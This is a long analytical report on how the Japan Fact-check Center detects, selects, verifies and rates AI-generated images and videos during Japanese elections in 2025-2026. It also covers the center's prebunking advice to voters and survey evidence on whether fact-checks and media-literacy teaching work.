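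Furuta concludes from the LDP's landslide that the influence operations were not strong enough to decide the election. The result supports this conclusion, since the accounts attacked Takaichi and her party still won easily. The posts may still have had some effect. Some voters may have turned against her without changing the outcome, and others may have rallied to her if they thought China was attacking her. Furuta nevertheless considers it serious that organised groups abroad tried to interfere in a Japanese election, and he wants Japan to learn from the defences that Taiwan and European countries began building earlier.

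## How the center picks and checks an image or video

In slides on fact-checking in practice, Furuta treats detection, selection and verification as separate problems for any public body that wants to do this work. At the center, the editors notice an image or video, decide whether it deserves an article and then test it, with help from readers and software.

### Finding a claim

Readers report some doubtful posts through a form or the center's LINE account. The Japan Fact-check Center was the first organisation in Japan to connect a LINE account to a chatbot from Meedan, a San Francisco non-profit that serves fact-checkers around the world. The bot answers readers' questions using the center's archive, which held more than 500 articles by early 2025.

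The editors also use Meltwater, a commercial tool that searches social media for chosen words. After an explosion at a shopping mall in Kumamoto in July 2026, Ayako Nezu searched for combinations of words such as "Kumamoto", "explosion" and "terror". She found about 9,900 posts by 5 August, nearly all of them on X. In the center's articles, the editors mostly use Meltwater to measure how far a known claim has spread, but it can also detect growing discussion of a subject. In December 2025, Shunsaku Kiyama, another of the center's writers, used it to show that posts about Japan's new health insurance cards had surged just before the changeover.

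Keyword searches work poorly for images and videos. If someone posts a video of pensioners cheering the prime minister and adds only a heart, the search has no words to match. Keyword searches can also return posts that deny a claim along with posts that spread it. No tool can monitor private conversations, yet word of mouth was the most common way false claims spread in a survey the Japan Fact-check Center commissioned from GLOCOM, a Japanese research institute.

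Recurring claims are easier to catch than new AI fakes, which have no earlier check in the archive. In July 2026, posts again claimed that the politician Shinjiro Koizumi wanted pensions to start at 80, and Nezu could point to an earlier check of the same claim.

### Choosing what to check

The Japan Fact-check Center's *JFC Fact-check Rules* sets out three criteria for choosing what to check. Breadth is the number of people a claim affects, depth is how serious the effects are, and closeness is how near they are to readers' lives. In the center's activity report, Tokyo outranks one of its wards on breadth, Covid-19 outranks a cold on depth, and Japan outranks Britain on closeness. The editors judge breadth by shares, views and readers' tips. The rules name no such measures for depth and closeness, so the editors rely on their own judgement.

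The Japan Fact-check Center gives priority to doubtful statements by politicians in the governing party because they hold power. It has therefore checked more statements by LDP politicians than by those of any other party.

The center checks facts, not opinions, but this rule is harder to apply to pictures than to sentences because the editors first have to work out what a picture implies. A photograph of a burning warehouse implies that the warehouse burned down, and a campaign poster implies that the candidate chose the slogan. A clip of invented pensioners cheering may imply only that those pensioners exist.

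Most articles state why the editors chose the item. They usually give the number of reposts and views on a certain date and quote replies from people who believed the post, often next to replies from people who doubted it. The examples below show how widely these figures vary, though none comes from the February 2026 election.

| Image or video | Month | Reposts | Views | Main evidence in the check |
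|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Temu warehouse | November 2025 | over 4,300 | 11.2 million | Garbled lettering |
| Giant hail in India | May 2026 | over 1,200 | 4 million | Impossible movements, AI detector |
| News report calling New Year shrine visits discriminatory | May 2026 | 1,600 | over 1.1 million | SynthID |
| G7 group photograph without Takaichi | June 2026 | over 800 | over 1.2 million | The original photograph |
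| Japanese footballer "Ren Aoki" taunting Brazil | June 2026 | over 770 | over 1.1 million | No such player in the squad |
| Poster of the Saitama governor | September 2026 | over 11,000 | over 530,000 | The governor's real slogan |

The poster had by far the most reposts but the fewest views, so which item looks more important can depend on which measure is used. The center also doesn't seem to have a fixed minimum for reposts or views. In May 2026 Nezu checked an altered army logo that had only about 180 reposts and 150,000 views. A Chinese military account had posted it, which probably made it more important than other posts with similar numbers.

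Replies help to separate a joke that everyone understands from one that some people take literally, and a dozen sincere replies are enough to justify a check. But replies are weak evidence of how many people believed a post, because few viewers reply, those who do may be unusually angry or gullible, and an editor picks which replies to quote.

### The burning warehouse

In November 2025, a post joked that a warehouse belonging to Temu, a Chinese online shop known for its low prices, had burned down, causing a total of 7,000 yen (about 45 dollars) in damage. The attached picture showed a large building on fire. Some people who replied thought the fire was real, and one asked in English whether it was.

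Kiyama examined the lettering on the building. Some of the orange letters were misshapen, so "TEMU" read as "TEHU". A square orange and white sign, apparently a logo, had an unrecognisable pattern. A real company would not put up such signs, but AI image generators have often drawn letters and logos badly. Kiyama concluded that AI had made the picture and that people kept sharing it as satire about Temu's prices. One person had already replied that the picture was obviously AI and had a Grok logo on it, but others apparently still wondered whether it was real.

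The American website PolitiFact had checked the same rumour, and possibly the same picture, almost eleven months earlier. In *Did a Temu warehouse go up in flames in China?*, Swann (2025) reported that a reverse image search had traced the picture to Grok. She also found no credible news reports of a recent fire at a Temu warehouse in China, which would have counted against the claim even if the lettering in the picture had no errors.

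Lettering is already a less useful clue than it was. The picture about New Year shrine visits, which spread in May 2026, looked like a frame from a television news programme and included several complete Japanese sentences, which Kiyama could quote in full. Someone may have added the text by hand, but a checker who relied on misspelled signs would have found nothing wrong.

Movement can still reveal that a video is AI-generated. In the 15-second clip of giant hail in India, a roof collapses before the ice reaches it. A second later, a block of ice lands on the bonnet of a white car and vanishes into the narrow gap between the car and a building. A checker has to go through the clip almost frame by frame to find such errors, which become rarer as generators improve.

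Professional editors also miss fakes. In late 2025 the news agency Kyodo and the Asahi Shimbun withdrew a photograph of a raccoon dog with a sea turtle in its mouth after learning that someone had altered it with AI. The town of Onagawa warned residents about a bear based on a picture that turned out to be AI-generated. Furuta pointed out at the time that other people had supplied these pictures to the newsrooms and the town. Asking where the pictures came from might therefore have protected them better than examining the images more closely.

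### Finding the original

Checkers often start by looking for earlier copies of an image. Google Lens searches the web for pictures that resemble one the user submits, and a checker can submit a still frame from a video. In August 2026, people shared a clip of an elephant rescuing a man from what they said was a flood in Nepal. The captions and edits varied, but the rescue footage was the same in every copy. Nezu used Lens to find a copy from 9 August, more than two weeks before the flood, and rated the claim false.

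The same method showed that a robbery "in Japan" had happened in Kuwait, and that a tsunami "in Venezuela" was the one that struck Japan in 2011. It works well on old footage with a new caption, which is still common. It is much less useful against a new AI video, because there may be no earlier copy. Failing to find one proves little, since Lens can only return pictures that Google has already collected.

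Finding the original can show that a picture was altered. Kiyama showed that the G7 photograph without Takaichi was an edited version of one in which she appears. The poster of the Saitama governor, Motohiro Ono, used the colours, layout and portrait from his official website. His real slogan promises the best place in Japan to live, but someone had added words to make it the best place in Japan for foreigners to live. Kiyama found the real slogan on Ono's website and the prefecture's pages, and published the check two days after the post.

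### The poster of Genta Koja

The center used several kinds of evidence to check the Okinawa poster in August 2026. Koja, a former deputy mayor of Naha, was about to run for governor with the support of the LDP and several other parties. The apparent original, which promised an Okinawa that serves the national interest, had already disappeared, but other accounts had posted similar pictures. Kiyama gave no figures for reposts or views and cited the approaching election as the reason for the check.

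He first looked at Koja's official website, where the slogan did not appear. This alone was weak evidence, because campaigns can print slogans they never put online.

Kiyama then traced the picture to a post on X from 21 August. An LDP member of the prefectural assembly, who was working for Koja, had replied that the campaign had never used such a phrase. He thanked the person for their support and asked them to understand that people might take the slogan in different ways. The post later became unavailable. His polite reply suggests he thought the person who posted it was a supporter, although others may have shared the picture to damage Koja.

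Next, Kiyama uploaded the picture to a public OpenAI tool, which reported a SynthID watermark from OpenAI. Finally, he asked Koja's campaign, which denied making the picture or sending any such message.

The watermark shows what kind of tool somebody used, but it does not prove that the poster was fake, because a campaign could also use ChatGPT to design a genuine poster. To judge whether the campaign had made it, Kiyama depended on denials from Koja's side, and a campaign has an interest in disowning a slogan that might lose votes. The denials are convincing because the slogan was missing from the website and the assembly member had objected to it publicly before the center published anything.

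OpenAI had not yet adopted SynthID in February. Kiyama could still have reported then that the campaign had not made such a poster, but he would have had less evidence that it was made with AI.

He published the article on 26 August, the day before official campaigning began and five days after the post. In February, a five-day check would have taken up almost half of the 12-day campaign.

### Watermarks, detectors and chatbots

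SynthID works in images, video, sound and text, but a detector for one company's watermark may not cover another's. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes the SynthID check in the Gemini app as a test for content from Google's own models. For Koja's poster, Kiyama used a tool from OpenAI. A checker who does not know which program made a picture may have to try several detectors.

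A positive result can settle a case quickly. eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) describes how Snopes, an American fact-checking site, found the watermark in a picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. Full Fact, a British fact-checker, found it in a picture of masked men carrying axes in a hospital, which some people said showed an incident in Birmingham. Full Fact did not need a special detector, because Google's reverse image search displayed a note that Google AI had made the picture.

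A negative result does not show whether an image or video is AI-generated, and neither does the lack of a visible watermark. According to Full Fact's *A fact checker's guide to spotting if something is AI*, people who pay for an AI tool can often generate pictures without a visible watermark.

Google's app also reads Content Credentials, a record of where a file came from and how it has been changed. Real photographs can carry this record as well as AI images, so it could help a photographer prove that a picture of a crowd is genuine. But the record is usually stored in the file's metadata, and uploading the file to social media often removes it.

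For the hail video, Kiyama used a detector from Hive that doesn't need a watermark, and it rated the clip as probably AI-generated. Kiyama listed the impossible movements first and used Hive's result as support. This makes sense because readers can replay the clip and see the roof fall too early, while a detector gives only an estimate and readers can't check how it was reached. By early 2025 the British company Logically had also given the center a tool for detecting fake videos, and the center was sending comments to make it work better in Japanese.

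General chatbots were a poor substitute just before the election. NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested three of them on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. With Sora's visible watermark removed, Grok failed to recognise the videos as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *情報戦・認知戦ニュースレター* (2026). ChatGPT did badly even though OpenAI also makes it. Gemini recognised every video that still had its watermark, but the other two missed some.

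The test dates from January 2026, and newer models may do better. But a voter who asked one of these chatbots about an unwatermarked fake video during the February campaign would usually not have learned that it was AI-generated. Grok also called a real rally fake, so a chatbot's answer was poor evidence of whether something was real or fake.

### When nobody can prove that AI was used

The center often doesn't need to know how someone made a picture, because the claim attached to it is false. In the check of Ono's poster, Kiyama did not say whether the person who added the words had used AI or ordinary editing software. He rated the poster false after comparing it with the official slogan. Likewise, the elephant clip could not show a flood that had not yet happened, whether or not the elephant was real.

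A claim can also be false because the person in it does not exist. A picture of "Ren Aoki" showed a man in a Japan shirt and quoted him in Portuguese, boasting that his team was already through to the last 16 of the World Cup. Brazilian fans replied angrily. Kiyama wrote that the picture seemed to be AI-made, but the claim was false because Japan's squad had no player of that name.

Checkers can also test whether an event happened by looking for the traces it should have left. For example, a fire at a big company's warehouse would normally appear in the news. In December 2025, a video citing the Asahi Shimbun claimed that the minister Kimi Onoda had frozen Chinese money in Japan. Kiyama found no such report, and Onoda called the story a complete fabrication and said the matter was outside her responsibilities.

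These methods suit a fake like the video of the dancing party leaders, which was based on a real broadcast. They are of little use against invented supporters, because nobody would expect the news to cover an unnamed pensioner praising the prime minister. For those, the checker must rely on flaws, watermarks and detectors, which are the least dependable tools. If none of them gives a result, the center can properly say only that it does not know whether the people are real.

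If the editors show that a picture is false but not how it was made, they can report only that they suspect AI. This may be why Furuta used the word "suspect" for the 16 fact-checks in February.

### Why short videos take longer

The slow step Furuta describes, turning a video into text, means writing down the spoken words, the captions and what happens on screen.

A short video can contain many separate factual claims. The narrator of the clip about Onoda said that the government had frozen 64,000 Chinese bank accounts and 18,700 properties, that it had used AI for months to monitor Chinese capital, and that the cabinet office, the police, the defence ministry and the financial regulator had all taken part. In another check that month, Nezu transcribed a 55-second video about a furniture company exporting rice before testing what the speaker said.

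The larger problem is the number of clips that nobody has checked yet. There were about 90,000 YouTube videos about the February election, and the center had two full-time employees a year earlier. If each video had lasted only one minute, watching them all once would have taken 1,500 hours, or almost the whole 12-day campaign for 16 people working eight hours a day. That doesn't include time to check claims or look at TikTok and Instagram.

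Software can transcribe speech much faster than people can, which should help with the first step, but somebody still has to check the transcript against the video. The center learned this when it checked the party leaders' debate and AI produced statements that nobody had made. A transcript also misses whatever a clip conveys without words, such as the dancing in the video of the leaders.

### Verdicts and corrections

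The Japan Fact-check Center keeps its articles short because readers tend to skip long ones, and each ends with the verdict. Under its rules, writers should avoid anonymous sources where they can, show why any expert they quote is reliable, and explain the context a reader needs. The article on Koja's poster names its writer and both editors, and lists the websites Kiyama used and the date he visited them. It also links to archived copies of the posts, without which readers could not have seen some of what he checked.

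| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accurate | No errors, and nothing important is missing |
| Almost accurate | Some errors, but most of the claim is right, including the important parts |
| Baseless | Too little evidence to test the claim |
| Inaccurate | Partly right, but wrong, incomplete or misleading on something important |
| False | Wrong, or missing something essential |

This scale suits written statements better than pictures. Kiyama concluded in his article on Koja that the picture was AI-generated and that the campaign had not made it, a conclusion that is not one of the five verdicts. This gives readers more information than "false" would, but it makes the results harder to compare and count.

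The difference between "false" and "inaccurate" can also be unclear. In August 2026 people shared a two-year-old video of a manhole cover blowing off near Shinjuku station as if it showed that day's storm. Nezu rated the claim inaccurate because it was misleading. She rated the elephant clip false, although it was also older than the event it supposedly showed. The ratings may differ because the manhole video did show a storm in Shinjuku, so part of the claim was true.

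The editors can publish a verdict of "baseless" while the facts are still unclear. Nezu gave this verdict to the claim that terrorists had caused the explosion in Kumamoto because investigators had not yet established the cause. The verdict allows the center to warn readers about an unsupported rumour before an election, but some may take "baseless" to mean "disproved".

When the editors find a mistake in an article, they call the change a correction if it alters the verdict and an amendment if it does not. They mark what they changed at the end of the article and keep a public list of corrections and amendments. If the facts change later, they can add an update. In May 2026 the Japan Fact-check Center amended an article on a false claim that China had barred Americans because of a hantavirus outbreak. The article reported seven infections, but the World Health Organization had already counted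 eight. The editors put in newer figures and kept the verdict, because China had announced no such ban. They made that amendment within days, whereas the error in the debate article of 5 February, three days before the vote, stayed up until June.

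## What the center advised voters to do

Checking a single image can take days, so the center also tries to prepare voters before they come across a fake. It published warnings before polling day, and it teaches a simple version of its methods through a booklet, free courses, training for instructors and a yearly contest for young people.

### Warning voters in advance

Prebunking means warning voters about a trick before anyone has used it on a new candidate, whereas fact-checkers test a claim after it has spread. This is possible because the same tricks often recur from one election to the next with different names. Voters who know a trick may then recognise a version that no newsroom ever checks. A warning published at the start of the campaign could also reach February's many early voters before they vote.

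According to Furuta's slides, the center explained before polling day what kinds of false information tend to spread during elections. After the vote, it published articles reviewing the campaign.

Claims of vote-rigging are well suited to prebunking because many start from something real that looks strange to people who don't know how elections work. Japanese broadcasters sometimes name a winner with zero percent of the votes counted, and viewers who already know how broadcasters make these calls have less reason to suspect fraud. A clip of party leaders dancing doesn't rest on such a misunderstanding. The center can warn that clips like this will appear, but it can't refute a particular clip in advance.

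Some of the best evidence for prebunking also concerns fraud. Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025) describes a study in *Science Advances* in which researchers warned people that they might see false claims about an election and told them how officials keep elections secure. This increased people's confidence in the results and reduced their belief in voter fraud. Brendan Nyhan, a Dartmouth government professor who worked on the study, says the approach worked because people learned facts that were new to them.

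If Nyhan is right, a general warning about deepfakes probably helps less than an explanation of how broadcasters call a result. The study also measured trust in elections, which is different from the ability to recognise a fake video.

The German news agency dpa has also used prebunking. Its fact-checkers made social media videos before the 2025 federal election, and it later prepared an analysis ahead of Bavaria's 2026 local elections. It sorts election disinformation into four groups: the election process, electoral law, polls and results, and party programmes and candidates. Most of these concern how elections work, a subject on which newsrooms can offer solid facts in advance.

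### Three checks for any post

The center's basic advice to the public is in its March 2025 booklet, *情報のウソ・ホントを見抜く力 ファクトチェックの3つの基本と4つの技術*. The booklet begins with a survey by the center and GLOCOM. When people saw false information, they judged it correct 51.5 percent of the time and wrong only 14.5 percent of the time, and otherwise did not know. The center tells readers that everyone makes such mistakes, including those who think only poorly informed people are fooled.

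Since nobody has time to examine everything, the center recommends three checks as a minimum.

The center advised voters to check who wrote a post by asking whether the person is at the scene, whether they are in a position to know, and when they posted. After the Noto earthquake of January 2024, for example, fake calls for rescue spread online. Some came from accounts that had been posting from abroad in foreign languages and suddenly asked in Japanese for help in Noto. They had copied posts by Japanese users to attract attention and earn money. The center also advised looking closely at an account's ID or a website's address, because anyone can use a famous person's name.

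The center advised voters to check the grounds for a claim. A post may attribute a statement to someone who never said it. Some claims need two checks. If a post cites a health ministry figure for deaths after vaccination, readers have to find out both whether the ministry published the figure and whether the vaccine caused the deaths.

The center tells readers to check what others report. If only anonymous accounts mention a major event, it says, the event almost certainly did not happen. In May 2023, for example, an AI-made picture appeared to show black smoke near the Pentagon. Large American news organisations would have reported a real explosion there within minutes.

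In the Pentagon case, some media in the United States and Japan reported the explosion as possible terrorism, so the center advises readers to compare several sources. It also reminds them that people directly involved in a story may describe it in a way that suits them.

These checks would have worked better on some of the February 2026 fakes than on others. Reports from several journalists at a Centrist speech could have shown that the crowd was real. But a voter checking a fake street interview could have learned little more than that an anonymous account had posted it, and anonymous people also post plenty of real footage.

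### How to look for the original

The booklet also explains four search techniques. The first is to narrow a web search by combining several keywords and limiting results to certain websites or dates. For example, adding "site:go.jp" to a search returns only pages from Japanese government websites.

The second and third techniques are to use Google Lens to find the original image or video, as the center's writers do. If Lens finds nothing, the center suggests searching YouTube for the name of the person in the video, the event or the venue. This can uncover the full version of a clip cut to a few seconds, or show that the Japanese subtitles on an English video are wrong.

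The fourth is to use public data, including government statistics and Google's Fact Check Explorer, which searches articles by fact-checkers around the world.

One piece of this advice could mislead people. The center says that a picture may be fabricated if an image search finds nothing similar, but a genuine photograph that a voter took at a rally an hour ago will not have any earlier copies either.

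### Can people still spot a deepfake?

Furuta recommended one of the center's guides, *ディープフェイクの見分け方* ("How to tell deepfakes apart"), in the same article for the June magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会 where he seemed to give up on recognising deepfakes by eye. He presented the guide as practical media literacy drawn from the center's checking work.

There is no contradiction if telling deepfakes apart involves more than looking at them. None of the booklet's three checks depends on how a picture looks, so a reader can investigate an account or find an original broadcast even if the fake looks perfect.

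Other institutions still teach people to look for flaws. A column from the University of the Ryukyus, in Okinawa, lists signs of a fake such as the wrong number of fingers, distorted lettering or buildings, and speech that doesn't match the mouth movements. It also recommends searching for the image and checking the primary source, which are likely to stay useful for longer.

Looking for flaws in a video has some value, and the center's own writers still do it, but it is dangerous to treat a lack of flaws as evidence that the video is real.

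| Advice | Does it depend on visible flaws? | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Look for odd fingers, lettering or mouths | Yes | Good fakes have few flaws, and real footage can look odd |
| Check who posted it | No | Honest people also forward fakes |
| See whether news organisations report it | No | They do not cover unnamed people or minor events |
| Find the original | No | A fully generated video has none |
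| Look for an invisible watermark | No | Many AI tools do not add one |
| Wait before sharing | No | The vote may come before the answer |

The booklet advises readers to take their time and avoid snap judgements. This is the only advice in the table that works without any skill. Voters who wait before forwarding a clip don't spread it in the meantime, even if they never find out whether it was real, and the delay gives fact-checkers time to publish. Waiting does less to protect voters' own opinions, because a clip can leave an impression on someone who never shares it.

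### Courses, instructors and contests

The booklet directs readers to the center's free courses, which cover both theory and practice. The center also trains people to teach others through a monthly 90-minute online session, according to its August 2026 newsletter. Participants who then complete an assignment receive a badge and materials to use in classrooms or workplaces.

Training teachers is a sensible way for a newsroom with so few staff to reach more people. But 90 minutes is short, and teaching materials about AI go out of date quickly. An instructor who learned in 2024 to look for blurred faces would be giving poor advice by 2026.

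The center and the company Classroom Adventure have also held a fact-checking contest for young people every year since 2024. Furuta (2026), in *情報の検証に必須の検索力を競うイベント「se4rch.net」 参加者を募集！*, announced its new name, se4rch.net. People aged 13 to 30 can enter for free, alone or in teams of up to three, and answer questions by searching the web. The center scheduled the 2026 Japanese round for 28 November. The five best entries go on to an international round on 12 December against participants from Taiwan, Thailand and Mongolia. The top three in that round share prizes worth about 300,000 yen (2,000 dollars).

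The new name emphasizes searching, which fits Furuta's view that people can no longer rely on their eyes. But a contest mostly attracts young people who already enjoy this kind of puzzle, so it probably does little for those who would never check a clip.

Shortly before the February vote, around 20 junior high and high school students attended a workshop in Tokyo on false information. They learned why it matters where information comes from and how to find primary sources, according to Japan Today's *Social media-savvy teens given chance to spot fake news in Japan election campaign*. This advice was similar to the center's, but it is unclear whether the center was involved. The article mentions the workshop in connection with digital platforms' efforts to share tips with young people.

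### Critical thinking is not the same as disbelief

In the booklet, the center defines critical thinking as examining information without immediately believing or rejecting it. People tend to accept what fits their views and dismiss what does not, so they can make the same mistake by believing every welcome picture or by calling every unwelcome one a deepfake.

The center's advice can only work if it makes people better at telling true from false, not just more suspicious. The distinction matters more now that fakes are common, because each warning about AI gives voters another reason to doubt real pictures, such as those of the Centrist crowd.

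Researchers at Chuo University in Tokyo tested whether getting people to think harder has this effect in a study for the communications ministry. The study, reported in March 2026 as *偽・誤情報の判別に知識および認知的熟慮が及ぼす影響*, consisted of an online survey and two online experiments with people aged 20 to 69.

The first experiment had 600 participants. Some of them began with the cognitive reflection test, three short problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost 11,000 yen together, and the bat costs 10,000 yen more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 1,000 yen, but then the bat would cost only 9,000 yen more. The correct answer is 500 yen.

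The researchers divided participants into three groups by the last digit of their birthdays. One group of 175 took the test and then saw the correct answers, a second group of 220 took it without seeing the answers, and a third group of 205 did not take it. All participants then looked at a mix of true and false news items and marked which ones they had seen before and which they thought might be true.

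The test had no detectable effect on how many false items people believed. Those who had seen the answers remembered seeing more of the true items but did not believe more of them. Among those who took the test, 61.5 percent got all three problems wrong, which the researchers took as a sign that many people online answer without stopping to think.

The second experiment had 810 participants and took place after the Centrist Reform Alliance was formed. Participants first answered three questions about politics, including which two parties had created the alliance. The researchers again gave the reflection test to only some of them. They then showed participants either nine or 17 news items and asked which ones they suspected were untrue. One of the false items was that the alliance's logo resembled that of a Chinese organisation.

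Political knowledge had a clearer effect than the reflection test. Among people who saw the long list and did not take the test, those who knew more about politics doubted more false items, about 45 percent more for each additional correct answer. Taking the test and seeing its answers helped only people with more political knowledge who saw the long list.

That last result is weak. It was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and appeared in only one of the conditions the researchers examined. Only 17 of the people who took the test with answers got all the political questions right. For people who got none of them right, the estimate was in the opposite direction, although that could easily be chance.

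People who knew more about politics and those who solved all three problems in the reflection test also doubted more of the true items. So their seemingly better judgement was partly general suspicion, which the center warns against.

### When checking makes things worse

In the Chuo survey, people with a stronger "critical thinking attitude" believed slightly more false claims, which seems more damaging to the center's advice. They believed about 3 percent more claims for each point on a scale from 3 to 15. The researchers asked 2,500 people about seven false claims in December 2025. About 62 percent had come across at least one, and 29 percent thought at least one might be true.

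The researchers measured this attitude by asking whether people listen to those they disagree with, try to be objective, and consider many points of view. These three questions measure open-mindedness more than the habit of examining evidence. A separate scale asked about habits such as checking a doubtful story's source. People who scored high on it had seen more false claims, although the researchers point out that they may simply have remembered more of what they had seen. They did not believe significantly more or fewer of the false claims.

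The survey therefore does not show that checking sources leads people to believe false claims. But people who said they check sources did not appear to believe fewer of them, which raises doubts about any campaign that tells the public to check. The researchers recommend teaching people that they sometimes cannot judge a claim on their own.

A 2024 study in Nature by Aslett and colleagues found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. This is a direct problem for the center, which relies heavily on searching in its advice. A person who types in the words of a false claim may find mostly pages that repeat it.

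Furuta argues in his slides that published fact-checks fill the gap because they appear above false information in search results. That helps with old claims, but not with a new clip that nobody has checked. For such a clip, the center's more specific advice to go straight to a candidate's website or look for the original broadcast should be safer than a general search, because voters are less likely to land on copies of the rumour.

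The Chuo researchers did not test this more specific advice. Their participants solved arithmetic problems and judged short news items, and nobody taught them to trace a picture or investigate an account. The results are a good reason not to expect much from slogans such as "think before you share", but they don't show whether the center's courses work.

### Adapting the advice to local elections

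The center published a new set of warnings on 4 September 2026, eight days after campaigning for governor of Okinawa began. Ayako Nezu's prebunking article focuses on races for governor, in which only one candidate can win and the two sides easily become hostile. She describes four kinds of false claim, with examples from earlier races.

The first is a fake picture or video of a candidate, such as the poster of Genta Koja. The second is an invented record or promise. In Okinawa, some posts blamed Governor Denny Tamaki for the decision to move an American military base to Henoko. Tamaki was not yet a legislator when the cabinet approved the move in 1999, and he later opposed it. In the 2024 race in Hyogo, people claimed that foreigners would be able to vote in local elections if Kazumi Inamura won, but she had not promised this.

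The third kind is the misleading clip. In Miyagi in 2025, posts suggested that Governor Yoshihiro Murai supported burial of the dead, although almost everyone in Japan is cremated. In the clipped debate, he had mentioned temporary burials after the 2011 earthquake and then said he had completely given up the idea of introducing burial. In Hyogo, a clip seemed to show the head of an investigating committee clearing Governor Motohiko Saito of workplace bullying. In the full video, he said quite a few people had reported harsh reprimands and the committee still had to assess whether these amounted to bullying.

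The fourth is the claim of fraud, such as posts during the Miyagi race that said someone had stolen ballot papers. The prefecture's election commission told the center that no theft had occurred.

Nezu then gives four pieces of advice:

- Look at reliable sources, such as candidates' official websites and accounts, the election commission and news reports.
- Find out what came before and after a quotation or clip, if possible by watching the original programme.
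- Trace where a picture came from, and check it for a watermark.
- If a post says that a certain newspaper or broadcaster reported something, look for the report on that outlet's own website.

The last point is a useful addition to the booklet because it deals with people who use a news organisation's name to make a rumour believable. The first needs some care because a candidate's website, though the best place to find out what they have promised, is a poor source on whether they have done something wrong.

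Nezu's examples also have an advantage over a general warning about AI because they give voters specific facts, such as what Murai said next. Nyhan's explanation suggests that prebunking works because of such facts. But most of the examples come from other prefectures, so a voter in Okinawa has to recognise the same trick when someone uses it on a different politician.

Despite the warnings, the Japan Fact-check Center reported on the day of the Okinawa vote that one-sided AI deepfakes and abusive posts were spreading along with false claims. Voters there could at least turn to the Ryukyu Shimpo, a local newspaper that was publishing fact-checks, and to NHK, which had analysed videos about the race. In a small town without such coverage, a voter who follows the center's advice to look for news reports about a candidate may find none, whether a claim about the candidate is true or false.

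## Whether the fact-checks reached voters and changed beliefs

Furuta's slides list five benefits of fact-checks: slowing the spread of a false claim, helping to stop it from coming back, giving people who search for it accurate information, supplying teaching material, and providing case studies for debates about regulation. A fact-check can slow a false claim only if it reaches people who might otherwise share it, but a teacher or lawmaker can use one that hardly any voters read.

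### Slowing a rumour and stopping its return

Furuta argues, plausibly, that false claims spread unhindered without fact-checks. Nobody has measured how much the fact-checks of February 2026 slowed that spread. Researchers would have to record how fast people shared a post before and after a fact-check appeared. They would also need to compare it with similar posts that nobody had checked, because most posts fade within days anyway. The center's articles usually give reposts and views for only one date.

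A little more evidence comes from Miyagi, where the local newspaper Kahoku Shimpo ran a fact-checking series called "Kaho Q Check" during the October 2025 governor's race. Shoichiro Nishido (2026), a law scholar at Tohoku University, suggested in notes for a prefectural panel that the series had kept slander and falsehood from eroding public debate, but said this still needed verifying.

The checking in Miyagi also started late. For *Local Media Initiatives to Counter the Spread of Misinformation*, Higuchi and Ando (2026) interviewed Kahoku Shimpo and Mediage, another outlet that checked claims in the race. Both began checking only after their reporters had confirmed on the ground that false information was affecting the election. By the time a rumour is visibly affecting an election, many people have already heard it. Waiting still makes some sense, since a newsroom that checks an obscure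 rumour may make it better known.

A rumour about the same governor, Yoshihiro Murai, returned despite earlier fact-checks. Murai dropped the idea of introducing burial in September 2025. Kahoku Shimpo checked claims about burial during the campaign, and Ayako Nezu used the subject as an example in her prebunking article a year later. On 23 November 2026, an X user claimed that Murai was promoting burial again and should lose his job. By 2 December the post had more than 9,200 reposts and 600,000 views. The attached picture came from a July 2025 NHK report about his criticism of another party. A prefectural official told the Japan Fact-check Center that the prefecture had not considered burial since Murai dropped the idea.

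The earlier checks did not prevent the rumour's return. They may have weakened it. At least one person replied to the post, saying Murai had not restarted the plan, but it is impossible to tell where that person learned this. Old checks should also make a new one faster to produce, yet the center published this one nine days after the post. Nezu acknowledges that similar claims keep spreading in new forms even though the center checks them at every election. The center argues, more modestly, that a recurring rumour gradually gains influence if nobody answers it.

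### Search results, teaching and public debate

Furuta says that fact-checks appear above false claims in search results. This helps only people who search, and the best Japanese evidence on how many do is a survey of 5,000 people conducted between 1 and 5 February 2024 and led by Shinichi Yamaguchi, an associate professor at GLOCOM. *Innovation Nippon 2024 偽・誤情報、ファクトチェック、教育啓発に関する調査研究* (Yamaguchi, Watanabe and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 39 percent said they searched the web for related keywords when they wanted to know whether something was true. Only 3.6 percent used fact-checking sites to find reliable information.

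The researchers also interviewed five people who had once shared false information and now checked what they read. These people found fact-checking sites through search, alongside other sources. They compared several sources and gradually became more or less confident in a claim, without treating any one source as final. This supports Furuta's view that search brings readers to fact-checks, but the researchers interviewed only five people and chose them because they already checked information.

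Search engines may also matter less than they did. In August 2026 the internet company CyberAgent surveyed 9,278 people and found that 52 percent used generative AI to search for information, and that the growth in use came mainly from people in their teens and twenties. A fact-check that ranks high in Google's results is unlikely to reach someone who reads only a chatbot's answer, unless the chatbot has drawn on it.

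The center's booklet uses many of its fact-checks as teaching material, but it is less clear whether the teaching works. In GLOCOM's summary of the 2024 survey, fewer than 9 percent of people who had learned how to verify information said they normally never check it, compared with about 31 percent of those who had not. However, people who like to check things may also be more likely to seek out training. People with higher media literacy were less likely to pass on false claims but no better at recognising them. Sharing less still does some good during an election, even when people cannot spot a fake.

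The effect on public debate is the easiest to confirm. Miyagi prefecture's panel on election information discussed the Kahoku Shimpo series, and Furuta uses the 16 AI fact-checks from February to argue for new rules. Fact-checks can also help researchers who want to ask voters about false claims, because they provide claims already shown to be false.

### The Toyo University survey

Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University ran his online survey from election night, 8 February, to 10 February. He approached 1,800 voters aged 18 to 79 and received 1,793 valid responses. He asked whether they had seen or heard each of five false claims from the campaign and whether they had thought it was true. The magazine of 明るい選挙推進協会 gives the results for all five.

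| False claim | Saw or heard it | Believed it, among those who had |
|---|---|---|
| Condominium prices are rising because foreigners buy as an investment | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Abolishing the Children and Families Agency would pay for tax cuts | 15.6% | 72.8% |
| A video of the crowd at a Centrist Reform Alliance speech was AI-generated | 11.8% | 67.0% |
| The Centrist co-leader Tetsuo Saito said some things matter more than human beings | 10.7% | 72.9% |
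| A photograph of the crowd at a Takaichi speech showed the New Year countdown in Shibuya | 5.9% | 65.1% |

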